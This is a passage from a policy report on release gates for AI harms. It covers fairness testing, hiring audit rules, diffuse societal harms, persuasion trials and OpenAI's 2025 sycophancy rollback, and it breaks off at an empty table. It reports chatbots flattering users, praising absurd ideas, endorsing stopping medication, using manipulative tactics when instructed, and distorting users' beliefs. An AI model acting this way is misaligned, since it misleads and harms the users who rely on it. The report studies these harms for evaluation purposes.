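Someone also has to decide which groups to test. Discrimination law provides a starting list that includes sex, race and age, but it usually doesn't name accents or dialects. Developers often don't know which users belong to which group. A company that wants to check whether its chatbot serves gay users as well as others would need to know which users are gay, and many would rather not say. It can instead pay volunteers, or write prompts in which the user mentions being gay, but those prompts show only how the model treats people who mention it.

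A model can harm people who belong to a particular combination of groups, or intersection, even when the figures for each group show no disparity. Suppose a hiring tool selects 60% of white women and Black men but only 40% of white men and Black women, and equal numbers of each apply. It then selects 50% of men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. The tool would pass separate gates that compare selection rates by sex and by race, even though a Black woman's chance of selection is a third lower than a Black man's.

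Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes or no for disability make 80 combinations, some with hardly any members. If each had its own gate, a good model would probably fail at least one by chance. A company could instead set pass marks for a few large groups, search the smaller ones for bad results, and check those results on fresh data before blocking a release.

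### The four-fifths guideline

American employers have worked with a numerical rule for groups since 1978, when four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a company hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. Hiring 48% of the women would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80, which is enough to meet it.

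A flag doesn't stop an employer from hiring, but the employer must conduct a validation study to show that the procedure is related to the job, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. For example, a fire service could defend a strength test that fails more women than men by showing that firefighters need the strength. The 0.80 mark is therefore weaker than a binding criterion, because an employer that falls below it can keep the procedure if it can justify it.

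The legal force comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which contains no ratio. As National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains, once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has a disparate impact on a group, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Guidelines gave employers a standard way to prove this.

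The federal government withdrew its support for the Guidelines in 2026. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring rules. On December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commission also voted that day to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. Title VII still applies, so workers and state agencies can sue, and courts may keep using the Guidelines' methods.

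In its announcement, OPM objects that the Guidelines encourage race-conscious decisions, and the same objection applies to any gate with a pass mark for groups. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 could reach 0.80 by adding points to the scores of one ethnic group, which Title VII forbids. It could instead drop a test question that is unrelated to the job and that members of that group often get wrong. Both changes produce the same ratio, so a gate needs to include a check of how a developer closed a gap as well as whether it did.

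The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. With 20 male and 20 female applicants, hiring rates of 60% and 45% mean that 12 men and 9 women are hired. Hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83 and remove the flag. Even a procedure that gives every applicant the same 50% chance would produce a ratio below 0.80, against either men or women, about 46% of the time.

In large samples, the four-fifths rule can miss differences that chance can't explain. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 60% of the men and 48% of the women are hired, 1,200 fewer women than men get jobs, but the rule doesn't flag the difference. When success rates are high, the rule also allows one group's error rate to be many times the other's. The voice assistant's scores of 80% and 99% give a ratio of 0.81, so it would pass even though one group gets twenty times as many wrong answers.

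The Guidelines allow for some of this by letting agencies disregard a large gap based on small numbers and act on a smaller gap that is both statistically and practically significant. A developer that adopts only the 0.80 threshold leaves out this discretion.

### New York City's audits without a pass mark

New York City requires employers to publish similar ratios but sets no minimum. Its Local Law 144, which took effect on July 5, 2023, covers software that screens people for hiring or promotion. The main duties are an independent audit every year, a public summary of the results, and notice to candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, comparing groups by sex, by ethnicity and by the two combined. Because the gate tests only whether an audit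 exists, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

The audits also measure only disparate impact by race and gender, as *Null Compliance*, a study of the law, points out. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a case in which the EEOC accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that ignores age would not look for this. Equal ratios also do not show that a tool works, since a tool that scored everyone at random would have ratios close to 1. When a reporter tested one interview app, it gave her 6 out of 9 for English competency although she had answered only in German.

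Few employers have published audit results. About ten weeks after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, nearly all with ratios above 0.8. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. The good ratios are also weak evidence, because an employer with a bad ratio may withhold it to avoid helping a rejected applicant sue.

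The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately, but has committed to adopting most of the recommendations.

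A pass mark alone would not have fixed these problems, because employers could still have declared their software exempt and the agency would still have missed most violations. But publishing the ratios without a pass mark helps only if somebody reads them and acts on them, and hardly any were available.

### Fairness measures that conflict

The four-fifths guideline and New York's law both compare selection rates. Other common measures compare errors, and a gate usually can't require all of them at once. In a hypothetical example, a lender's software judges 100 applicants over 30 and 100 under 30, and the two groups have different base rates, meaning the share who would repay.

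| | Over 30 | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would default, but approved | 5 | 8 |
| Share of good payers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 45% | 24% |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 89% | 67% |

The software is fair by one measure, since it makes each kind of error equally often in both groups. But the ratio of approval rates is 0.53, far below four-fifths. Approval is also a less reliable sign of repayment for younger borrowers, since a third of their approved loans go bad, compared with a ninth for older borrowers.

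The lender can't remove all these differences by adjusting the software. To make approved loans equally likely to be repaid in both age groups, while still approving 16 good payers under 30, it could approve only 2 defaulters in that group. It would then wrongly approve 2.5% of younger defaulters and 10% of older ones. To equalise approval rates at 45%, it would have to lend to 45 younger applicants, at least 25 of whom would default. Those loans could leave the borrowers worse off.

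The conflict follows from the definitions. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, T the share of good payers the software approves, F the share of defaulters it approves, and V the share of approved loans that borrowers repay. Then F = T × p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V. If T and V are the same for both groups but p differs, F must also differ, unless the software never approves a defaulter. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, published proofs of such conflicts in 2017.

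A gate that required every fairness measure to be equal across groups would block almost any model that makes errors, wherever base rates differ. Someone therefore has to choose the measure before the test, as with a pass mark. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, observe that this choice is often left to AI researchers and evaluators, who make it ad hoc.

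Truong and colleagues propose a way to make the choice explicit. Evaluators first state what harm or benefit a system distributes, then separate the "morally decisive" factors, which can justify different outcomes, from the "morally arbitrary" ones, which can't. A system is fair if people with the same decisive factors face the same distribution of outcomes, regardless of the arbitrary ones. If the decisive factor is whether a loan applicant would repay, the lender should equalise its error rates across groups. If nothing justifies a difference between applicants, it should equalise approval rates.

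Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't settle which factors are decisive. The lender may say that only repayment matters. A younger applicant may answer that her generation defaults more because lenders have charged it higher interest, so the base rate reflects unfair treatment. The two can at least see that they disagree about the past and about who should bear its consequences, which further testing of the software would not resolve.

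### Stereotyping, erasure and demeaning portrayal

All these measures are designed for systems that allocate something, such as jobs or loans. A language or image model can also harm a group by how it portrays the group, which researchers call representational harm. It may stereotype people by making every Roma character in its stories a thief, erase them by drawing a hundred weddings without one same-sex couple, or demean them with insults and jokes. These portrayals don't allocate anything, so there are no selection rates to compare.

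Developers can measure some group harms in a model's output. Truong and colleagues describe three main approaches, drawing on a review that found 15 measures. A distribution-based test counts how often the model connects a neutral word with a group, for example how often its engineers are men. Developers then need a standard to compare the result with. If a fifth of real engineers are women, the standard for the model's engineers could be a fifth, to match the profession, or half, to treat the sexes equally. Reasonable people disagree about which standard to use, and the same output could pass under one and fail under the other.

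Classifier-based tests change only the group in a prompt and use a second model to compare the answers. A tester might request a reference letter for "him" and then for "her", and check whether the letters describe the man as brilliant and the woman as pleasant. This gives a clear comparison, but the second model can be biased too. Truong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which toxicity measurements that ignored dialect and culture flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

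Lexicon-based tests count words from a list of slurs and other offensive terms. They take little effort to run and are easy to repeat, but they would miss politely written stories that cast Roma characters as thieves, and might penalise a history lesson that quotes a slur to explain it. They can't detect erasure at all, because the harm lies in what the text leaves out.

Research has found serious problems with the construct validity of these tests (whether they measure what they are meant to measure). Truong and colleagues report that some widely used benchmarks contain typos and missing words, or compare sentences that vary in several ways at once. If two sentences mention different nationalities and different jobs, nobody can tell which one caused the model to treat them differently. Other benchmarks compare groups that aren't comparable, and different measures of the same bias can give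 contradictory results. Whether a model passes might then depend on which benchmark the developer picked.

Even a well-built test may not measure how a model's output affects the people concerned. In the review by Rismani and colleagues, 321 of the 367 fairness measures (87.5%) assess the model or its output. Measures related to dignity are rare, but all of them examine how users interact with the output, which is closer to the harm a demeaning portrayal causes. A developer could ask Roma readers how the stories affected them, but would have to repeat this for each group and each kind of output.

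A release gate can still use the current tests in limited ways. A crude test is enough to justify blocking a model that produces slurs in answer to ordinary questions. As with sycophancy, a company can also compare each update with the previous version and investigate a sharp rise in measured bias. An absolute score, such as 92% "unbiased", is a poor pass mark because it may depend more on the benchmark than on the model.

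### When a group rejects the measure

Members of a group may object to a test even if the developer runs it perfectly. If a toxicity filter treats a minority's dialect as offensive, a developer can improve a model's score by training it to avoid that dialect. The model would then pass, but from the speakers' point of view, the gate would have caused their dialect to be erased.

Sometimes people object to the whole product. Software that guessed people's sexual orientation from their faces, with equal accuracy for every ethnic group, would pass a per-group gate on accuracy, but greater accuracy would only make it more useful to someone who wanted to persecute gay people. The EU's AI Act largely bans systems that use biometric data to infer race, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, as Fry notes, regardless of how evenly they perform across groups.

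Fry argues more broadly that the way regulators define and calculate risk reproduces existing inequalities and excludes marginalised groups. The argument is persuasive as a criticism of who chooses the measures, but less so as a reason to stop measuring, because people who face discrimination often need figures to prove it.

### A say in the criterion, or a power to object

If the choice of measure depends on values, the people likely to be harmed have a strong claim to take part in that choice. They may also know about harms that engineers miss. For example, a Deaf user could tell a developer that its model describes deafness as a tragedy in every story, a pattern that checking for slurs would not detect.

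One project shows that outsiders can do part of this work. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) argues that the public is generally excluded from identifying and classifying harms. More than 25 volunteers answered the project's open call and met at least every two weeks from June 2023. They used a public database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to develop nine categories of harm with 69 subcategories. They then labelled sample cases separately and revised the definitions where their labels differed.

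This is evidence that a mixed group can agree on what counts as a harm, but not that it can agree on a pass mark, which is harder because a stricter mark has drawbacks. People who answer an open call tend to have spare time and an interest in AI, so they may not represent those most at risk. A developer could pay participants and recruit them through several organisations, but members of the same group would still disagree. Some Deaf people, for example, consider deafness a disability, while others regard themselves mainly as a linguistic minority.

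Truong and colleagues cite research in which members of the public interpreted the same fairness measure differently depending on the explanation. Participants might approve a company's lending software if told only that it "makes equal errors," but reject it if shown the ratio of 0.53. Participants therefore need to see the competing measures side by side, with worked cases, before anyone knows the model's results.

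A power to object would give affected groups more influence than consultation does, because a company can consult people and then ignore them. The strongest form of this power would let each group veto a release. But if one group wanted a model to discuss slurs so that people can learn their history, and another wanted it never to print them, either could block every version. A veto would also give great power to whoever claimed to speak for a group, and the group's other members might have no way to remove that person.

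A power to delay is more workable than a veto. A panel from an affected group could have two weeks to examine a model and object by giving examples and explaining the harm. The developer would have to repair the model or answer in public, and an independent reviewer would decide whether the answer was good enough. A tendency to portray Roma people as thieves would probably delay the release until the developer fixed it, whereas a dispute over how many of the engineers a model depicts should be women might end with a published explanation. Full vetoes make most sense for products built around one community, such as a model trained on recordings of an Indigenous people's elders, because the developer can ask the community's existing representatives and a refusal doesn't affect other products.

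## Harms spread thinly across many people or a whole society

Roma readers who object to a model's stories can point to the stories as evidence. Many other people have no such evidence, because AI affects each of them only slightly or damages something they share with everyone else.

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, discusses public authorities that use AI to help decide matters such as welfare claims. If the system wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant suffers an individual harm. If officials can't tell whether the system applied the law correctly, they also become less accountable, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit. Smuha calls this "societal harm", damage to an interest of society that goes beyond the sum of individual interests. This report calls the same thing "collective harm", a term Smuha uses for the sum of the harms to a group's members.

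Diffuse harm is the sum of many small individual losses. If a shopping assistant nudges 50 million people into wasting £2 a year each, the total is £100 million, even if nobody else loses anything. Few of them will notice, which Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem, and nobody will go to court over £2, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. People can also give up a protection that matters to others. A voter may let a company use her data to target political messages, but she can't consent for everyone else affected by the election result.

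Societal harm typically builds up through repetition, appears late and has many contributors, so it is hard to catch at a release gate. Suppose people start reading chatbots' summaries instead of their local newspapers. No single summary does any damage. Three years later, some of the papers close, and by then the developers have replaced their models several times. Five companies' chatbots contributed, along with search engines, advertisers and the papers' owners.

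### Why every release can pass

Developers can contribute to this kind of damage even if they all follow their own rules perfectly:

1. Each new model adds almost nothing to the harm that existing models already do.
2. A gate judges one model at a time, and passes any model that adds almost nothing.
3. Every model therefore passes.
4. Together, the models do serious damage.

The first premise is often true of a minor update or a small company's model, but it is less plausible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that when many organisations depend on one model, its biases can spread to hiring, lending and content moderation. Such a model could do serious damage on its own, which a gate could in principle prevent.

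The second premise depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, ten releases each raised a risk by 3%, and all passed a 5% limit because the baseline rose with each one. A gate that compared each release with the models available at the start would stop the second, because the total increase would be about 6%. But the second developer could fairly complain that its release added no more risk than the first, which passed.

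The damage in the last step is also uncertain, because small effects don't always add up. If one popular chatbot leans slightly left and another slightly right, their effects on an election may largely cancel out. Flattery and emotional dependence are different, since every model that encourages them pushes its users in the same direction.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a starker version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times, and each press increases his victim's pain by too little to notice. By the end the victims are in agony, and each torturer is plainly to blame for his own victim's suffering. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no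 torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that ordinary reasoning about consequences is enough to explain why such an act is wrong. A victim who says "it doesn't hurt" at the start and "it's agony" at the end must change his answer somewhere, so some button presses make a noticeable difference. A torturer can't know whether his press will, but on average he adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, which is as bad as torturing one person.

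Other philosophers have challenged both steps of Kagan's argument. Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that a victim's answer could change even if no single press made him feel worse, because words such as "agony" have no sharp boundary. Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 to using averages. In a long supply chain, waste and spare stock can absorb one shopper's decision, so its expected effect may be far below the average.

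Kagan's reasoning applies well to elections, because a single vote can decide one. A slanted chatbot that moves 500 votes will probably not change any result, but it might decide a close race, and a developer can include that chance in its estimate of the harm. Public trust has no such threshold, so the case for protecting it relies more on Parfit's principle. Developers could defend releasing a model with an argument similar to Budolfson's objection, that if they withheld it, people would use a competitor's instead.

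Pressing the button in Parfit's torturers example benefits nobody, but a chatbot that slightly weakens public trust may also help millions of people with their work. Parfit's principle therefore can't show that every such release is wrong. It does suggest that a developer shares responsibility for the total harm, though each developer's share is hard to work out. Uuk and colleagues similarly conclude that AI providers should bear responsibility for potential costs to society.

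### How pollution law divides up a total

When an American river fails its quality standard, the Clean Water Act requires regulators to work out how much of the pollutant it can take each day and divide that amount among the sources. Suppose a river can take 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a day. Regulators might keep back 100 as a safety margin, allot 300 to farms and allow 12 factories 50 each. A factory that discharged 60 would break its limit, even if 60 kilograms alone would not kill any fish. The EU has a looser rule for new projects. Developers who must assess a project's environmental impact must also consider how its effects combine with those of other existing and approved projects.

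The American method avoids the single-release problem because regulators still judge one factory at a time but derive its limit from the total for the river. This works because they can measure phosphorus in kilograms, whereas nobody has a unit for public trust. Smuha accepts that AI's effects on society are harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that the World Justice Project already rates countries on separate elements of the rule of law. A similar index for public trust could show that trust was falling, but not how much each chatbot contributed to the decline.

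Other parts of environmental law don't depend on dividing up a total. The EU gives everyone a right to environmental information held by public authorities, a chance to comment on projects, and access to the courts without having to show personal harm. Smuha proposed similar rights for AI, as well as published impact assessments and an agency to monitor AI's effects on society. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems still fall outside EU rules.

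Where nobody can measure a model's contribution, regulators could use the number of users as a rough proxy. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this approach, requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections and public debate. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that less advanced models can also cause widespread disruption through manipulation and discrimination. This is a good objection for diffuse harm, since a less advanced chatbot with 100 million users could easily do more damage than a more advanced one with a million. A start-up's first model has no users at launch, but an established company that updates its chatbot knows roughly how many people the new version will reach.

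### Marginal risk and competitor clauses

Developers also consider other companies' models in their own rules, but mostly as a reason to require less of themselves. Their argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a baseline.

OpenAI and Google each use different baselines at different stages. To decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021 in its biology threshold for novices, and Google assumes a baseline without generative AI in the misuse thresholds of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Neither baseline includes recent models, so small improvements from one model to the next are counted together.

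However, both companies also consider what competitors have released when they decide whether safeguards are good enough. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

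Competition makes such clauses attractive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development as a collective action problem. A company that takes time over safety may lose the advantage of being first, and many of the people it protects are not its customers. If its customers then move to a careless competitor, the public may gain little from its caution.

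OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 51% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If another company then released a model that stopped only 20%, OpenAI could go lower still.

The strength of the marginal-risk argument depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second unprotected model may add little risk, at least until the first company repairs its safeguards. OpenAI's clause covers only dangers of this severe kind, but a developer could make the same argument about a diffuse harm, where it is much weaker. Emotional dependence, for example, grows with the number of people who use chatbots and the time they spend on them. Suppose a new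 companion chatbot attracts 10 million users, and 8 million of them leave an equally habit-forming competitor. The other 2 million add to the total number of users, however many similar products already exist. To estimate the chatbot's marginal risk, the developer would need to know how many of its users were new to such products.

### How large a trial would have to be

A developer has to detect its own model's effect before it can work out its share of a diffuse harm. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot, and its slant raises one candidate's share of their votes from 50% to 50.5%, a gain of 50,000 votes. An experiment would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005², or about 157,000, people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level.

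| Shift in vote share | Votes moved among 10 million people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500,000 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 200,000 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 100,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 50,000 | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 10,000 | 3.9 million |

A large company could afford the half-point trial, since paying 314,000 participants $3 each would cost less than $1 million. Making the trial realistic would be harder, because people would have to use the chatbot as they normally do for weeks before a real election and then report truthfully how they voted. The trial would also be ethically awkward, because it would move nearly 800 votes.

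A gate that tests only for statistical significance favours developers that run small trials. With 1,100 people in each group, a trial would miss the half-point shift about 94% of the time. Even if such a trial found no difference, the true shift could plausibly be as large as four points, or 400,000 votes. A better rule would require developers to show that the largest plausible effect is below a set limit, which would give them a reason to recruit more people.

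### Trials of persuasion

Published experiments have found effects much larger than half a point, partly because the researchers told the models to persuade people. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for election candidates in conversations with voters. In their American experiment, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of support. One that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These are changes in attitude, so a 4-point change doesn't mean that 4% of people would switch their vote.

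Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the number of facts a model gave mattered more than its size or its use of personal information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Google DeepMind has developed a test of manipulation that a company can use before a release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards, while the others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. Both the cards and the model's messages favoured one side.

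The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both chat groups. In one group they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did. The version with manipulative instructions used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its answers, compared with 8.8% for the version without them, but it was not significantly more effective. On investments, it was better than the other version at strengthening opinions people already held. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference. Results in India usually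 differed from those in the other two countries.

Manipulative tactics don't reliably change minds, so a developer can't replace human trials with an automatic count of those tactics. It may need separate trials for each subject and country. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 people in each condition for each subject, enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points. They measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the effects may have faded later. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

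A pass mark based on opinion change alone would also fail a model that persuaded smokers to quit by giving them accurate evidence. A limit on how often a model uses manipulative tactics avoids this problem. A developer can defend such a limit even if the tactics don't work, because trying to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong in itself. The developer could set the limit before testing and block a model that exceeded it by using these tactics without being told to.

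Google has already used human trials in a release decision. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model was better at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. The model stayed below the alert thresholds, and Google judged it acceptable to deploy. If Google had compared the model only with its predecessors, it would have run into the single-release problem. The alert thresholds can catch a slow rise across releases, provided Google doesn't raise them as its models improve.

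### Emotional reliance and disempowerment

Emotional reliance takes longer to develop than persuasion, which can happen in minutes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and to socialise less. However, participants chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots made people lonelier overall.

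A developer could turn this design into a gate by randomly giving people the old or new version and comparing their scores on a dependence questionnaire. With 490 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. But small average changes matter in a large population. Suppose dependence follows a bell curve and is severe more than two standard deviations above the original average. Raising the average by 0.1 standard deviations, which the trial would probably miss, would increase the share of severe cases from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 600,000 more people among 100 million users.

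*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, used AI to search about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for a related harm, "disempowerment", in which a chatbot distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's conspiracy theory, or write a message that the user sends to his partner without thinking. The study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains its model to please users could make the problem worse.

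The study mostly measures potential harm, because Anthropic usually can't see what a user does after a conversation. It could still support a gate that compares model versions. Anthropic could have a new model answer messages from past conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast misbehaviour, and block the model if the rate of potential harm rose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth rise from 1 in 1,300, Anthropic would need about 560,000 conversations for each version, far fewer than it has already analysed. The test would miss some harm that develops over many messages, because it would cover only the new model's next answer.

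Such a gate could stop things getting worse, but it would treat the present rate as acceptable. If a service has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 77,000 of them. Nobody has shown how many of those leave someone worse off, and a developer would need to know that to set an absolute pass mark.

### Loss of variety

AI can also harm people collectively while helping each person who uses it. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike, so readers as a group got less variety.

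Withholding one model won't restore variety if the others offer the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. A gate that tested one model at a time could miss this overlap, because a model whose answers vary may still produce the same range of answers as other models.

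Variety is much easier to measure than dependence. A developer can have two versions answer the same thousand prompts, use software to score how similar each version's answers are to one another, and refuse to release a version that is clearly more repetitive. The developer should also compare the answers with those of other companies' models. An absolute pass mark would be arbitrary, because nobody knows how much sameness it takes to damage a culture. The right amount of variety also depends on the task, since people want it in poems but not in answers about drug doses.

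### The dispute over manipulation

Developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs in a release gate. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation that September, and Google kept it in the April 2026 version of its framework. The EU's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also covers persuasion and manipulation.

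The Code has brought harmful manipulation back into OpenAI's rules, but without a pass mark. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, covers manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". This fits poorly with the Code, which commits signatories to define measurable tiers for the risks on its common list. However, the public document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have given regulators more detail.

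OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing a model beforehand. In 2025 it said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for labels that show where online content came from. It also prohibits customers from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates influence operations. Monitoring makes sense against an operation that runs thousands of fake accounts, because it might expose them. A test of how well the model argues would reveal little, since the operation's success depends on its money, accounts and audience.

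Google's threshold concerns people who talk to the model directly. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. King argues that developers need to examine this danger because models are getting better at natural conversation. Google calls its threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach it, reasoning that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

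The companies are therefore partly discussing different dangers, and OpenAI's argument is much weaker for the one that concerns Google. If a chatbot slightly favours one candidate, its conversations look normal and no customer has broken a rule, so monitoring for abuse won't detect the slant. A controlled experiment is much better at detecting it, and can be run before release. Testing before release matters most when the developer will publish the model's weights, because the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies.

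Google's threshold still leaves out most diffuse harm. A half-point shift in votes can decide an election without a "substantial" change in any one person's beliefs. The EU's AI Act has a similar limitation, because it bans manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

OpenAI could keep its monitoring and still run a trial like Google's before each major release. With about 1,100 people in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a model that shifts opinions by six percentage points, and could hold that model back. It would need about 140 times as many people to detect a half-point shift.

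## Deciding on a release when no good metric exists

A developer that can't run a trial large enough to detect a small harm still has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts instead of live users. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

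OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the only evidence it could weigh against the good results was the testers' unease. It finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too agreeable, and staff changed its instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts users' reports that ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication.

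*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the same decision from inside the company. In the A/B test, people were more likely to return daily to the new version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to keep conversations going, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. After the failure, OpenAI returned to its March version. A rollback only helps if the earlier version was better, and chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, including March's, were too sycophantic.

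### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would make that decision based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing ...". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a harm that nobody can measure directly.

OpenAI did build new tests. Its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included a sycophancy score, which fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who may be delusional or manic. OpenAI added both to its standard checks for future models in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). By March 2026, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*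 (2026), OpenAI was also simulating long conversations with difficult users, because some problems appear only after many messages.

The later results were mixed. The scores below are shares of acceptable answers. They come from several different tests, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Release | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
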